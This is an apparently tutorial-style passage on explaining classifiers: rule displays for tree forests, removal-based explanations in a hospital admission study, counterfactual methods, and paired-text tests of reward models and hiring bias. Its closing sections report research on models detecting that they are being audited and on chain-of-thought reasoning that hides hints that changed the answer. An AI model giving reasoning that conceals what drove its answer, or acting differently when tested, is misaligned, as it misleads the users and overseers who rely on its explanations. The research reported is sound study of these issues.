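In the credit case, a bank account manager and a data scientist examined a forest of 200 trees with 7,085 rules, trained on Australian credit card applications. They first noticed a common rule with low accuracy. It applied to unemployed applicants with no income and previous defaults, some of whom the data listed as approved. Most similar applicants had been rejected, so the manager changed these labels to "rejected". After retraining, the forest's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.2%.

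They then sorted the rules by anomaly score. The top rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants and applied to only one person, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience. The manager judged the approval an error. The second rule approved applicants with some debt, a low credit score and a driver's license. Most of them also had an income and no previous defaults, which the manager considered the real reasons for approval.

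Of the 20 highest-scoring rules, the pair traced two to wrong labels and 16 to misleading associations of this kind. They corrected the labels, added artificial training cases to weaken the associations, and retrained the forest, which raised accuracy to 88.6%.

The score therefore led them to rules they considered faulty. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence because the 500 test cases included artificial ones that the same manager had helped to label. Part of the gain may reflect closer agreement with the manager's judgment. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether adding randomly chosen cases would have helped as much.

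In the stock-trading case, a boosted model with 1,000 trees and 81,000 rules predicted whether a stock's price would rise, fall or stay stable over the next seven days. A trader noticed that rules for stocks with small price movements predicted stability, except for one that predicted a rise for banks. Banks had grown during the training period but not during the test period. The trader removed the industry feature, later added new price indicators, and dropped nine features that seemed redundant. Accuracy rose in steps from 56.3% to 59.2%.

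In a three-month trading simulation, the final model earned an excess return of 48.7%, but this is a poor guide to future profits. Three months is a short time to judge a trading strategy. The trader had also revised the model in response to its performance on a test set from May to August 2023, so its final accuracy on that set probably overstates how accurate it would be on new data.

Li and colleagues presented RuleExplorer at the IEEE VIS conference in November 2025. The experts they interviewed found it easy to use, but no user study has yet compared it with RuleMatrix or ExMatrix. Selecting the rules took about a minute for the credit model and three to four hours for the stock model.

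### Grouping the trees or replacing them

An analyst can also reduce a forest to its most representative tree, the one with the smallest average distance to all the others. In simulated classification tasks, Mairhöfer and colleagues found that this tree matched the forest's use of features more closely than the other methods they compared. At least one other method reproduced the forest's predictions better, so a summary that matches the predictions well may still misrepresent which features the forest uses. A single tree may also contain splits on irrelevant features.

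Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, divide the forest into groups of similar trees and choose a representative for each. To compare two trees, they match each rule in one with the closest rule in the other that has the same label. For each feature, the distance between two rules is

1 − (length of the overlap) / (length of the longer interval)

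If glucose ranges from 70 to 200, the conditions "above 130" and "above 140" overlap for 60 units, and the longer interval is 70 units, so the distance between them is 1 − 60/70, or about 0.14. Averaging over features and rules gives the distance between the trees. Two trees with the same rules have a distance of zero, even if they apply the tests in a different order.

For each group of trees, one plot shows how often the trees use each feature at each level. Another assigns every rule to the closest rule of the group's representative tree and shades the intervals that many of the rules share. Plotting the groups separately preserves differences that a single summary would hide. In a forest that identified types of glass, the trees in two groups always split on barium first, while those in a third often began with magnesium or sodium. But the shading blurs the limits of individual rules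 and doesn't show which conditions belong to the same rule.

Both participants in a two-person study completed the basic tasks, but one couldn't tell how well the groups represented the forest. The display also uses colors for features and classes, and these colors become hard to distinguish when there are many.

*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, replaces the model with a surrogate trained from decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. Each stump has a weighted vote, and the user chooses how many stumps to include. On breast cancer data, three stumps matched more than 97% of the original model's labels, and 11 matched all of them. On diabetes data, eight stumps matched more than 90% of the labels, and the best surrogate, which had many more stumps, matched about 96%.

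These figures come from the training data. The original model was also an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model similar to the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, so it was relatively easy to imitate with stumps. A sum of stumps can't represent interactions in the score, and it can't reproduce the labels of a model that outputs "at risk" when exactly one of glucose and BMI is high.

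The user can adjust a stump's threshold and see which cases end up on the other side of it, but this changes only the surrogate. DeforestVis handles two classes, several thousand cases and a few dozen features.

| Display | Keeps | Loses or hides |
|---|---|---|
| ExMatrix | Every rule, and each tree's vote on a chosen case | Legibility, once there are too many rows |
| RuleExplorer | Common and anomalous rules, with access to the rest | Most rules until the user zooms in |
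| Groups of trees | Differences between groups, and the level at which trees use each feature | The exact limits of individual rules |
| DeforestVis | Thresholds and weights for single features | Interactions and the model's own rules |

### Choosing what to display

1. Check what access is available. Without the trees, the only option is a surrogate.
2. To explain one decision, show only the rules that apply to the case. If there are still too many, a smaller selection may help. D'hondt and Vens (2026) present BellatrExplorer, a dashboard that summarizes a forest's prediction for one case in one to three typical rules.
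3. To explain the whole model, count its rules. Show them all if readers can examine each row. The limits of 60 rules for RuleMatrix and 80 for RuleExplorer are a rough guide. A display with thousands of thin rows can reveal broad patterns but not individual rules.
4. If there are too many rules and the aim is to describe general behavior, select a reduced set. Report its fidelity on held-out cases, and how many rules it leaves out.
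5. If the aim is to find faults, use a hierarchy that gives access to every rule, and examine the anomalous ones as well as the common ones.
6. Test any conclusion on the full model. If a rule suggests that low income leads to rejection, change the income of several applicants and see whether their labels change.

The choice of selection method in step 4 matters more when the trees are deep. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method for boosted ensembles. When the trees had seven levels, its rule sets had an R² (the share of variation in the outcome that they explain) about 50% higher than those of the best competing method. With three levels, R² was 8% higher. R² here measures how well the rules predict the true outcome, rather than their fidelity to the ensemble.

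A display is unreadable when rows merge on the screen, when colors are hard to tell apart, or when a reader can't find the rules that apply to a given case. A pattern that disappears when the user sorts the rows differently is another warning sign. Long rules can be a problem even in a short list. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues report that people using SuRE, an earlier rule display, almost always examined no more than two conditions at a time. A simple test is to ask two people to use the display to predict the model's label for the same few cases, and compare their answers with its output.

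## Grouping cases by the features that decide them

A rule display shows which cases each rule covers. An analyst can also start from the cases and group those whose labels depend on the same few features, which requires only black-box access to the classifier. This grouping works best for data with hundreds or thousands of yes/no features, such as the medications a hospital can give. Each patient receives only a few, and two patients can get the same label for different reasons.

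### Class Signatures

Krause and colleagues made an early attempt at this with Class Signatures, which works with yes/no features and two classes. The analysis has four steps, which they call model, contrast, cluster and rank.

1. Train a classifier and compute a score for every case.
2. Choose a high and a low threshold, and keep only the cases that score above the high one or below the low one. This removes cases about which the model is uncertain.
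3. Divide the high-scoring cases into groups with similar feature values. Do the same separately for the low-scoring cases.
4. Rank the features by how well they distinguish each group from the others.

The result is a matrix with one column per group and one row per feature, which in the hospital example is a medication. In each cell, a bar extends right for the share of the group that received the medication and left for the share that did not. The bar's color shows the patients' true outcomes, and a darker background means that the medication distinguishes the groups better. A long bar to the right on a dark background therefore marks a medication that most of this group received and most other patients did not. The user can read down a column to put together a rule that describes the group.

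A year later, the team had changed its approach. In *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) report that groups based on scores mostly reflected the structure of the dataset, not how the model made its decisions.

For example, Models A, B and C agree on the score of each of the four hospital patients, so Class Signatures would produce the same matrix for all three models. Patients 1 and 2 would form one group and Patients 3 and 4 the other. Glucose and BMI would distinguish the groups equally well, even for Model C, which ignores glucose.

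### Removing features until the label changes

In the 2017 workflow, the program alters each case to find out which features its label depends on. It uses a method from Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, who wanted to explain why a classifier had labeled a web page as adult content. They define an explanation as a set of words E in a document D that meets two conditions, where L is the label:

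- L(D without E) ≠ L(D), so removing all the words in E changes the label.
- L(D without E′) = L(D) for every smaller set E′ within E, so removing only some of them does not.

One form of instance explanation is a small set of features of one case whose removal or change alters its label. Such explanations can be short even when the whole model is too large to summarize. Martens and Provost's data had 73,730 different words, and a surrogate decision tree with 327 nodes reached a fidelity of only 87%. For a linear model, the program found an explanation of at most 30 words for 84% of pages, and the smallest explanation for each of those pages averaged about 15 words.

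Krause and colleagues adapted the search as follows.

1. Remove each feature that is present in the case, one at a time, and record how the score changes.
2. Leave out the feature whose removal moved the score furthest toward the other label.
3. Repeat with the remaining features until the label changes. If no removal affects the score, pick a feature at random.
4. Put back any feature that turns out not to have been needed.

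Suppose a model predicts hospital admission from three medications. The score starts at 0.1, increases by 0.3 if the patient received a drip, and increases by 0.5 if the patient received an antibiotic, a heart drug or both. The threshold is 0.5. For a patient who received all three, the search could run like this:

| Step | Medications left | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | drip, antibiotic, heart drug | 0.9 | admit |
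| Remove the drip | antibiotic, heart drug | 0.6 | admit |
| Remove the antibiotic (random choice) | heart drug | 0.6 | admit |
| Remove the heart drug | none | 0.1 | send home |
| Put the drip back | drip | 0.4 | send home |
| Also put the antibiotic back | drip, antibiotic | 0.9 | admit |
| Put the heart drug back instead | drip, heart drug | 0.9 | admit |

The program removes the drip first because it has the largest effect on its own. Putting it back doesn't restore the label, so the program drops it from the explanation. The final explanation is "antibiotic and heart drug", and both parts are necessary.

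The same search distinguishes Models A and C. If "high glucose" and "high BMI" are yes/no features, the explanation for Patient 3 is high glucose in Model A and high BMI in Model C. In Model B, removing either feature changes the label, so there are two explanations. As with partial dependence, the difference comes from inputs that are not in the data.

The original program left a case unexplained if the explanation became too long or the label never changed. Krause and colleagues removed the length limit to get a complete picture of the data. If the label never changes, their program lists every feature the case has.

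### Predicting hospital admission

Cases with the same explanation form a row in the main display. The row names up to three of the features and gives the number of any others. One bar shows the predicted labels, with hatching for errors, and another shows the size of the group and the true outcomes. The last column gives an odds ratio, which compares the group's outcomes with everyone else's:

odds ratio = (positives / negatives in the group) / (positives / negatives among the others)

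Its 95% confidence interval is

exp( ln(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

where a and b are the numbers of positives and negatives in the group, and c and d are the same numbers for the others. An odds ratio of 1 means that the group has the same outcomes as everyone else. The display marks a row in red if the interval includes 1.

Krause and colleagues developed this workflow during a year of work with a doctor and a machine learning expert from NYU Langone Medical Center. When the hospital's emergency department admits a patient, preparing a bed takes about two hours, during which the patient occupies an emergency bed. Predicting admissions could let staff start preparing beds earlier. Medication orders are the earliest recorded sign of admission, so the team tried to predict it from these orders alone.

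The first dataset covered 5,980 patients and 398 medications. The hospital admitted 28% of the patients. The team used 1,196 patients for training and 4,784 for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen admitted patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who went home. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A neural network reached 0.80 on the test patients, while logistic regression and a random forest reached 0.79.

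The team hid groups of 20 or fewer patients, which left 2,201 patients. The table shows four of the remaining groups, with odds ratios calculated from their counts.

| Explanation | Patients | Admitted | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium chloride | 313 | 99 | 1.20 | 0.93 to 1.56 |
| Ibuprofen | 231 | 13 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.23 |
| Vancomycin | 185 | 136 | 8.7 | 6.2 to 12.2 |
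| Diatrizoate meglumine | 103 | 31 | 1.09 | 0.71 to 1.68 |

Two of these rows make medical sense. Vancomycin is an antibiotic, and most patients in its group stayed in the hospital. Ibuprofen is a painkiller, and most patients in its group went home, probably because their pain had a harmless cause.

Sodium chloride was the most common explanation but a weak indicator of the outcome. It is the salt solution in a drip, which staff use to hydrate patients or to deliver other drugs. Patients with this explanation were admitted at close to the overall rate, and the network wrongly predicted that 93 of them would go home. It relied on the drip because the data contained no better predictor for these patients.

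### The item matrix

To see why a group contains errors, the user opens a matrix of its patients. Each row is a distinct combination of medications, with a bar showing how many patients received it. The first column shows the predicted label, again with hatching for errors. Each of the other columns is a medication, and a filled cell means that the patients in that row received it. The program places the medications that best separate the labels and errors on the left and sorts the rows by them, so the user can read from left to right to see what distinguishes the patients.

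The matrix showed that, among patients given a sodium chloride drip, the network predicted admission for those who also received other drugs and discharge for those who received only the drip. One row of the main display can therefore contain both labels.

Patients with identical records but different outcomes appear in separate rows of the matrix. No classifier that uses only these features can classify all of these patients correctly. In one group of 25 patients, the explanation was a pair of drugs for asthma and chronic lung disease, the only medications in their records. The hospital admitted 28% of these patients, the same as in the whole dataset, so knowing about the two drugs didn't help predict admission.

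Diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast agent that patients receive before a scan, posed a similar problem. An order for it shows that a doctor wanted a scan but not what the scan found. Some combinations of other drugs separated the outcomes within this group, but Krause and colleagues warn that a rule based on them would overfit the patients in the display. The team concluded that it needed more information about the patients, such as their final diagnoses.

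### Missing medications and label leakage

The second dataset had 154,580 patients, 1,709 medications and 15,422 diagnoses. The team first trained models without the diagnoses. Although the dataset was much larger, the best test AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.68.

A histogram of the scores showed that many patients had exactly the same score. The main display showed that these were 62,776 patients with no recorded medication, about half of the test set. The next largest group had only about 2,000 patients. The network predicted that all patients without medication would go home, but the hospital had admitted more than 11,000 of them. The team suspected a fault in how the data had been recorded. The first dataset had contained no such patients, and removing them from the second brought the AUC back to 0.80.

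The team kept these patients for the rest of the analysis and added the diagnoses, which raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.88. Part of this rise is probably due to the missing medications, because the earlier model had no information about half of the patients.

Nearly all the explanations now consisted of diagnoses. The hospital had admitted 114 of the 115 patients in the "sepsis" group and 290 of the 293 in the "small bowel obstruction" group. The largest group, with 2,619 patients, had the diagnosis "unspecified", and the hospital had admitted about 80% of them. Under an earlier policy, doctors could omit the diagnosis if they admitted the patient. So for some patients, the diagnosis was missing because they had been admitted, which was the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

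This made the team suspect label leakage, where a feature contains information about the outcome that would not be available in time for a real prediction. Doctors decide on admission at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so a model that needs the diagnosis makes its prediction too late to save much time. Krause and colleagues describe the model as "an approximate lookup table for diagnosis admission rates".

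A high test AUC can't rule out leakage, because the test data contain the same feature. The display can't prove leakage either, because sepsis is a good medical reason to admit someone, and a diagnosis recorded well before the decision would be a legitimate feature. The suspicion came from what the doctor knew about the order of events. If records have timestamps, a developer can check for leakage by retraining the model with only the information available when staff need the prediction.

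The experts preferred the model that used only medications, despite its lower AUC. They knew which of its predictions were reliable, so they could act on clear cases, such as a patient on vancomycin, and wait for the doctor's decision in unclear ones. Their preference is reasonable, but the study didn't measure how much waiting time either model would save.

### Weaknesses of the removal search

**Larger sets than necessary.** Step 4 removes superfluous features, but it can't replace an explanation with a smaller one made of different features. Suppose a model adds 0.15 to the score for each of three medications (a drip, a painkiller and a stomach drug) and 0.45 for an antibiotic, a heart drug or both. The threshold is 0.5, and a patient who received all five scores 0.9. Removing the antibiotic or the heart drug alone has no effect, so the search removes the other three one by one, which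 lowers the score to 0.75, 0.60 and finally 0.45. Restoring any one of the three would raise the score back above the threshold, so step 4 keeps them all. But removing just the antibiotic and the heart drug would also lower the score to 0.45.

Martens and Provost prove that their search always finds a smallest set of words if the model is linear. Each word then contributes a fixed amount, so removing the words with the largest contributions first reaches the threshold with the fewest removals. They give no such guarantee for other models.

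One case can have several valid explanations, as both sets in the example above show. For the adult web pages, Martens and Provost's program found an average of 25 explanations per page for the linear model, including 12 equally short ones, even though it stopped extending its search after finding ten. The 2017 display uses only one explanation per case, so the grouping depends partly on how the program breaks ties. For Model B, the display could put Patient 3 in a "high glucose" row and Patient 4 in a "high BMI" row, although both features matter equally for both patients. An analyst can check for this by computing several explanations per case and counting how many cases could move to another row.

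**Absent features.** The search removes features but never adds them. Krause and colleagues restricted it this way because adding an unrelated feature with a strong effect could outweigh the rest of the case. As a result, the method can't show that a patient is predicted to go home because she did not receive an antibiotic.

The restriction also makes some rows ambiguous. In the second dataset, the medication-only network predicted discharge for patients with no medication. If a patient's only drug was ibuprofen and the network predicted discharge, removing the ibuprofen would not change the label, but the program would still list ibuprofen as the explanation because it was the only feature present. The same row can also contain patients for whom ibuprofen did determine the label. In the first dataset, every patient had at least one medication, so removing the last one created an input that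 did not occur in the data.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) make a related distinction between two forms of explanation. A necessary reason is something true of the case without which the label would be different. A sufficient reason is something not true of the case that would have changed the label, as in "with an income of $35,000, Alice would have received the loan". Amgoud and Cooper argue that people should find necessary reasons more useful because these are shorter and fewer, but they base this on earlier research and did not test it themselves.

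Necessary reasons do not always exist when features have more than two values. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a classifier that recommends an outing with a friend. It recommends the beach if the weather is hot, the mountains if it is mild and the friend likes climbing or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it recommends the cinema. Changing the temperature to hot or the hobby to skiing would change the recommendation, but changing the temperature to mild or the hobby to climbing would not. No feature or combination of features therefore guarantees a new label when it changes. This is one obstacle to extending the 2017 workflow, which handles only yes/no features and two classes.

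Explaining every case took Krause and colleagues up to several hours even for small datasets, so they did it before the analysis began. Testing every combination of features would take far longer. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, with a logistic regression that predicts viewers' gender from the films they have watched. For one viewer with 34 films, the smallest explanation had six, and finding it took 117 minutes. There are over 1.3 million ways to choose six films out of 34. Removing six films one at a time takes 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 189 queries, and because this model is linear, the explanation would be just as small.

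Finding a smallest set of changes is computationally intractable (NP-hard) for tree ensembles. Amgoud and Cooper prove that it is also NP-hard for classifiers written as logical formulas, even when all features are yes/no.

Ramon and colleagues compared the one-at-a-time search with two alternatives on 13 datasets. Each alternative estimates the importance of the features by fitting a simple linear model to queries near the case, then removes features in order of importance until the label changes. The original search was usually faster, but it was sometimes very slow and failed to find explanations for some nonlinear models. They see LIME-C, the alternative that uses LIME to estimate importance, as a favorable substitute because it performed well overall. However, it samples randomly, so a second run can give a different explanation. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*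 (2020) reports a similar pattern for images. The removal search took 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 26 for LIME and 35 for SHAP, but its times varied more.

After the team hid the small groups, 2,201 of the 4,784 test patients remained, which is fewer than half. The other patients had explanations shared by at most 20 people. The common rows therefore don't fully describe the model, and the analyst should report how many cases they leave out.

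### One explanation for a whole group

In the 2017 workflow, the program explains each case separately and then groups identical explanations. Several newer methods instead search for one change that alters the labels of many cases. *ReasonX* defines group explanations as those shared by similar cases with the same prediction. It also lets the analyst describe a type of case, such as "age 20 or over", without listing individual people.

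A shared change doesn't always work for everyone. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) used 18 datasets to compare 14 methods for finding changes that alter a prediction. One method, AReS, looks for fixed changes that apply to the whole population. On census data about income, its changes produced the desired label for only 17% of cases. GLOBE-CE, which applies the same kind of change to everyone but varies its size, succeeded for nearly all cases in the comparison.

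GLANCE, which looks for changes that suit particular groups, succeeded about as often as methods that explain one case at a time. But its changes were less realistic, because a change that works for the center of a group can push members at the edge into unusual combinations of values. T-CREx, another group method, found smaller and more realistic changes, but these rarely altered the label. Furman and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every measure.

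Two methods for classifiers of graphs (networks of connected points) address the problem of having too many explanations that each apply to few cases. *COMRECGC* (2025) first groups changes that are similar but not identical. It then repeatedly selects the change that covers the most cases not yet covered. *GCFX* (2026) uses a similar selection to explain as many inputs as possible with as few examples as possible.

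The same idea could shorten the hospital display. Merging the row for "morphine" with the row for "morphine and sodium chloride" would make room for more of the rare cases. The merged explanation would no longer be exact for every patient, so the row should also show the share of its patients whose label changes when the shared features are removed.

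## Varying the input of a classifier that reads text

The methods described so far change features that have their own columns, such as glucose. A classifier that reads film reviews or job applications receives only a string of words. Properties such as tone, length or an applicant's apparent gender have no column to overwrite because they are spread over many words. To change one of these properties, the analyst has to produce a second version of the text.

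Setting a patient's glucose to 150 gives exactly one altered row, but an analyst can make a review sound more negative in many ways, and the classifier may score each version differently. The new text can also differ from the original in ways the analyst didn't intend.

### From an attribute to an average difference

The basic procedure has six steps.

1. Name the attribute and define it narrowly. "Longer" can mean more facts, or more words for the same facts.
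2. Produce pairs of texts that differ in this attribute.
3. Check that the attribute changed and that little else did. Discard the pairs that fail.
4. Submit both texts of each pair to the model with the same instructions and settings.
5. Subtract the two scores in the same direction every time, and average the differences.
6. Report the spread as well as the average. If the model returns only labels, count the pairs whose label changed in each direction.

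*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models that grade texts, shows how to write down the first three steps. For each attribute, it specifies which part of the text to change, the rule for changing it, and the conditions a pair must meet. Its instructions for shortening a review are to remove only redundancy and filler, keep every fact, number, name and claim, and add nothing.

Step 3 is hard because people disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers checked 282 claims that a language model had rewritten. They judged 81.8% to be consistent with the original, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25.

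### Substituting, deleting and rewriting

The simplest way to make a pair is template substitution, where the analyst writes a sentence with a gap and fills it with different words, so that the two texts differ in exactly one place. The most common problem is that one of them sounds odd. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) filled templates with the names of racial groups and asked models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. Most models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all groups. The researchers suspect that this is an artifact, because American writers usually mention race only when a person isn't White, so a phrase like "White president" is rare in the text the models learned from.

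An analyst can also delete a word, which requires no new wording, and record how far the model's confidence in its original label falls, as in the removal-based explanations of web pages. But the remaining text is often no longer a sentence, which makes it an off-data point. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They reduced a question about what Tesla had spent Astor's money on to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 80.6 out of 100 on the full questions and 31.7 on the shortened ones.

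How much erasing words affects a model depends on how the model was trained. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, counted a text as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For a model trained to follow general instructions, erasing important words made 20% to 81% of texts abnormal, depending on how the researchers chose the words. When a second language model filled the gaps with new words, 1% to 11% of texts were abnormal. Both methods had little effect on a version of the model trained specifically for the task.

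Using a language model to rewrite the input produces the most natural texts, and it can change attributes, such as tone, that replacing a single word can't. The model's typical error is to change other things too. When told to alter only the sentiment of a review, for example, it may also correct the spelling or tidy the format.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to reduce this error. It studies reward models, which score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human preferences. Developers use these scores to train language models, so they need to know whether a reward model favors, say, long answers regardless of quality.

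Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't show whether length itself affects the score, because the long answers may also be more helpful. The marginal plot has the same flaw. Comparing each answer with a version rewritten to a different length removes much of the problem, but the difference in score then includes the effect of everything else the rewriter changed.

Their solution is to rewrite each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Let R be the score, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be text y rewritten to have or to lack the attribute. The estimated effect is

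- R( Re(Re(y, 0), 1) ) − R( Re(y, 0) ) for a text that has the attribute
- R( Re(y, 1) ) − R( Re(Re(y, 1), 0) ) for a text that lacks it

Neither line includes the original text's score. If the rewriter always corrects spelling, both of the texts being compared have correct spelling, so the correction doesn't affect the comparison.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change the score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The table shows the scores for two of the reviews and the effect of the vowel according to each comparison.

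| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect, original and rewrite | Effect, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The typos caused the two-point drop in the first review's score that seems, with a single rewrite, to come from the vowel. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate's error grew as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

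In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a classifier that should respond only to sentiment. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The estimate from simply comparing averages changed greatly with the selection. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate, unlike the double-rewrite one, drifted downward.

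They then examined several leading reward models. The estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger with the simple comparison than with double rewriting, so the models' apparent preference for long answers may be mostly an artifact of the comparison. One of the models had been designed to correct faults in another, including its bias toward length. According to the double-rewrite estimate, the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

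Reber and colleagues prove that the method is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not interact with the attribute or with the parts of the text that stay the same. The first assumption can fail. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model graded ordinary rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites that added an attribute averaged 9.38, and those that removed one averaged 7.97. The grades cover overall quality, so they don't show how large the resulting bias would be. Reber and colleagues also had no objective measure of rewrite quality and judged it by reading examples. The method is cheap to try, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

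### A paired test of language models as recruiters

Substitution works well when the attribute is an applicant's apparent race, because a name fits naturally into a résumé. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a method economists use to test employers for discrimination. For 6,006 real job postings, they created 24,024 pairs of invented applicants, identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. They told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone screen. They showed each model one applicant at a time.

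The gap in the table is the percentage of "yes" answers for White names minus the percentage for Black names.

| Model | Released | Gap, percentage points | Distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | no |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | no |

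Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favored Black names and four showed no clear gap. After a correction for testing 14 models, seven of the nine results remained significant. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training produced it. But only one of their models dates from 2023, and the experiment can't identify the cause.

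The average also doesn't show how often the name changed the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, favoring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is the 2.12-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it favored the Black name in about 2,180 of them and the White name in about 1,460, so most of the differences canceled out in the average.

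A name is only one way to signal race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' answers to the same requests for medical, salary and legal advice shifted when a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement signaled the user's race. For a single type of signal, the shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. For a single group, the shifts from different types of signal had a correlation of only about 0.66. The type of signal therefore mattered more than the group, and in some cases two types indicated bias in opposite directions. Results based on names, such as those of Gao and colleagues, may not hold for dialect.

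### Comparing the edit with a harmless one

If changing a name or gender changes the label, the analyst still has to check whether any small edit would have done the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer to 14.1% of the questions. Without this comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

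One paper recommends comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, because larger edits change more answers. On one question about patient care, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases grew from 5% to 60% of the text. The paper used this comparison to repeat an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of those concerned gender. But the study had only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, so the tests could have missed small effects.

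Comparing against paraphrases can still detect a real effect. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. It changed the label only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because most scores were far from the threshold. Analysts should therefore use scores rather than labels when they can get them, although many commercial language models don't provide scores.

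Showing a model both texts of a pair at once can also reveal that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. The models always declared a tie when asked to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, or that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie in such an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model ranks real applicants.

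Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the contrast by placing it among applications of varying quality, and had the models rate and decide on single applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. An applicant's position in the list had an effect at least comparable to that of any group; the first applicant gained 0.11 places on average. In the yes/no task for hiring, the gap was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. This figure is an average over five models, so it doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues. One of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, had a gap of about one point in favor of Black names in the larger study, and a gap that size in one model can disappear in the average.

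### Comparing the influence with the stated reasons

Unlike most classifiers, a language model can also write out reasons for its answer. Many models produce a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. An analyst can check this reasoning with paired inputs. If a change to the input alters the answer, the analyst can see whether the stated reasons mention that change.

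Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two newer models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

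*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. With the five hints that consisted of added text, the models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. According to a language model used as a judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate varied from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the hints, it was lowest for the one about an earlier conversation, at 35.5%.

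These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, almost twice its rate in the 2025 study, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. The experiment had no harmless edit for comparison, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did.

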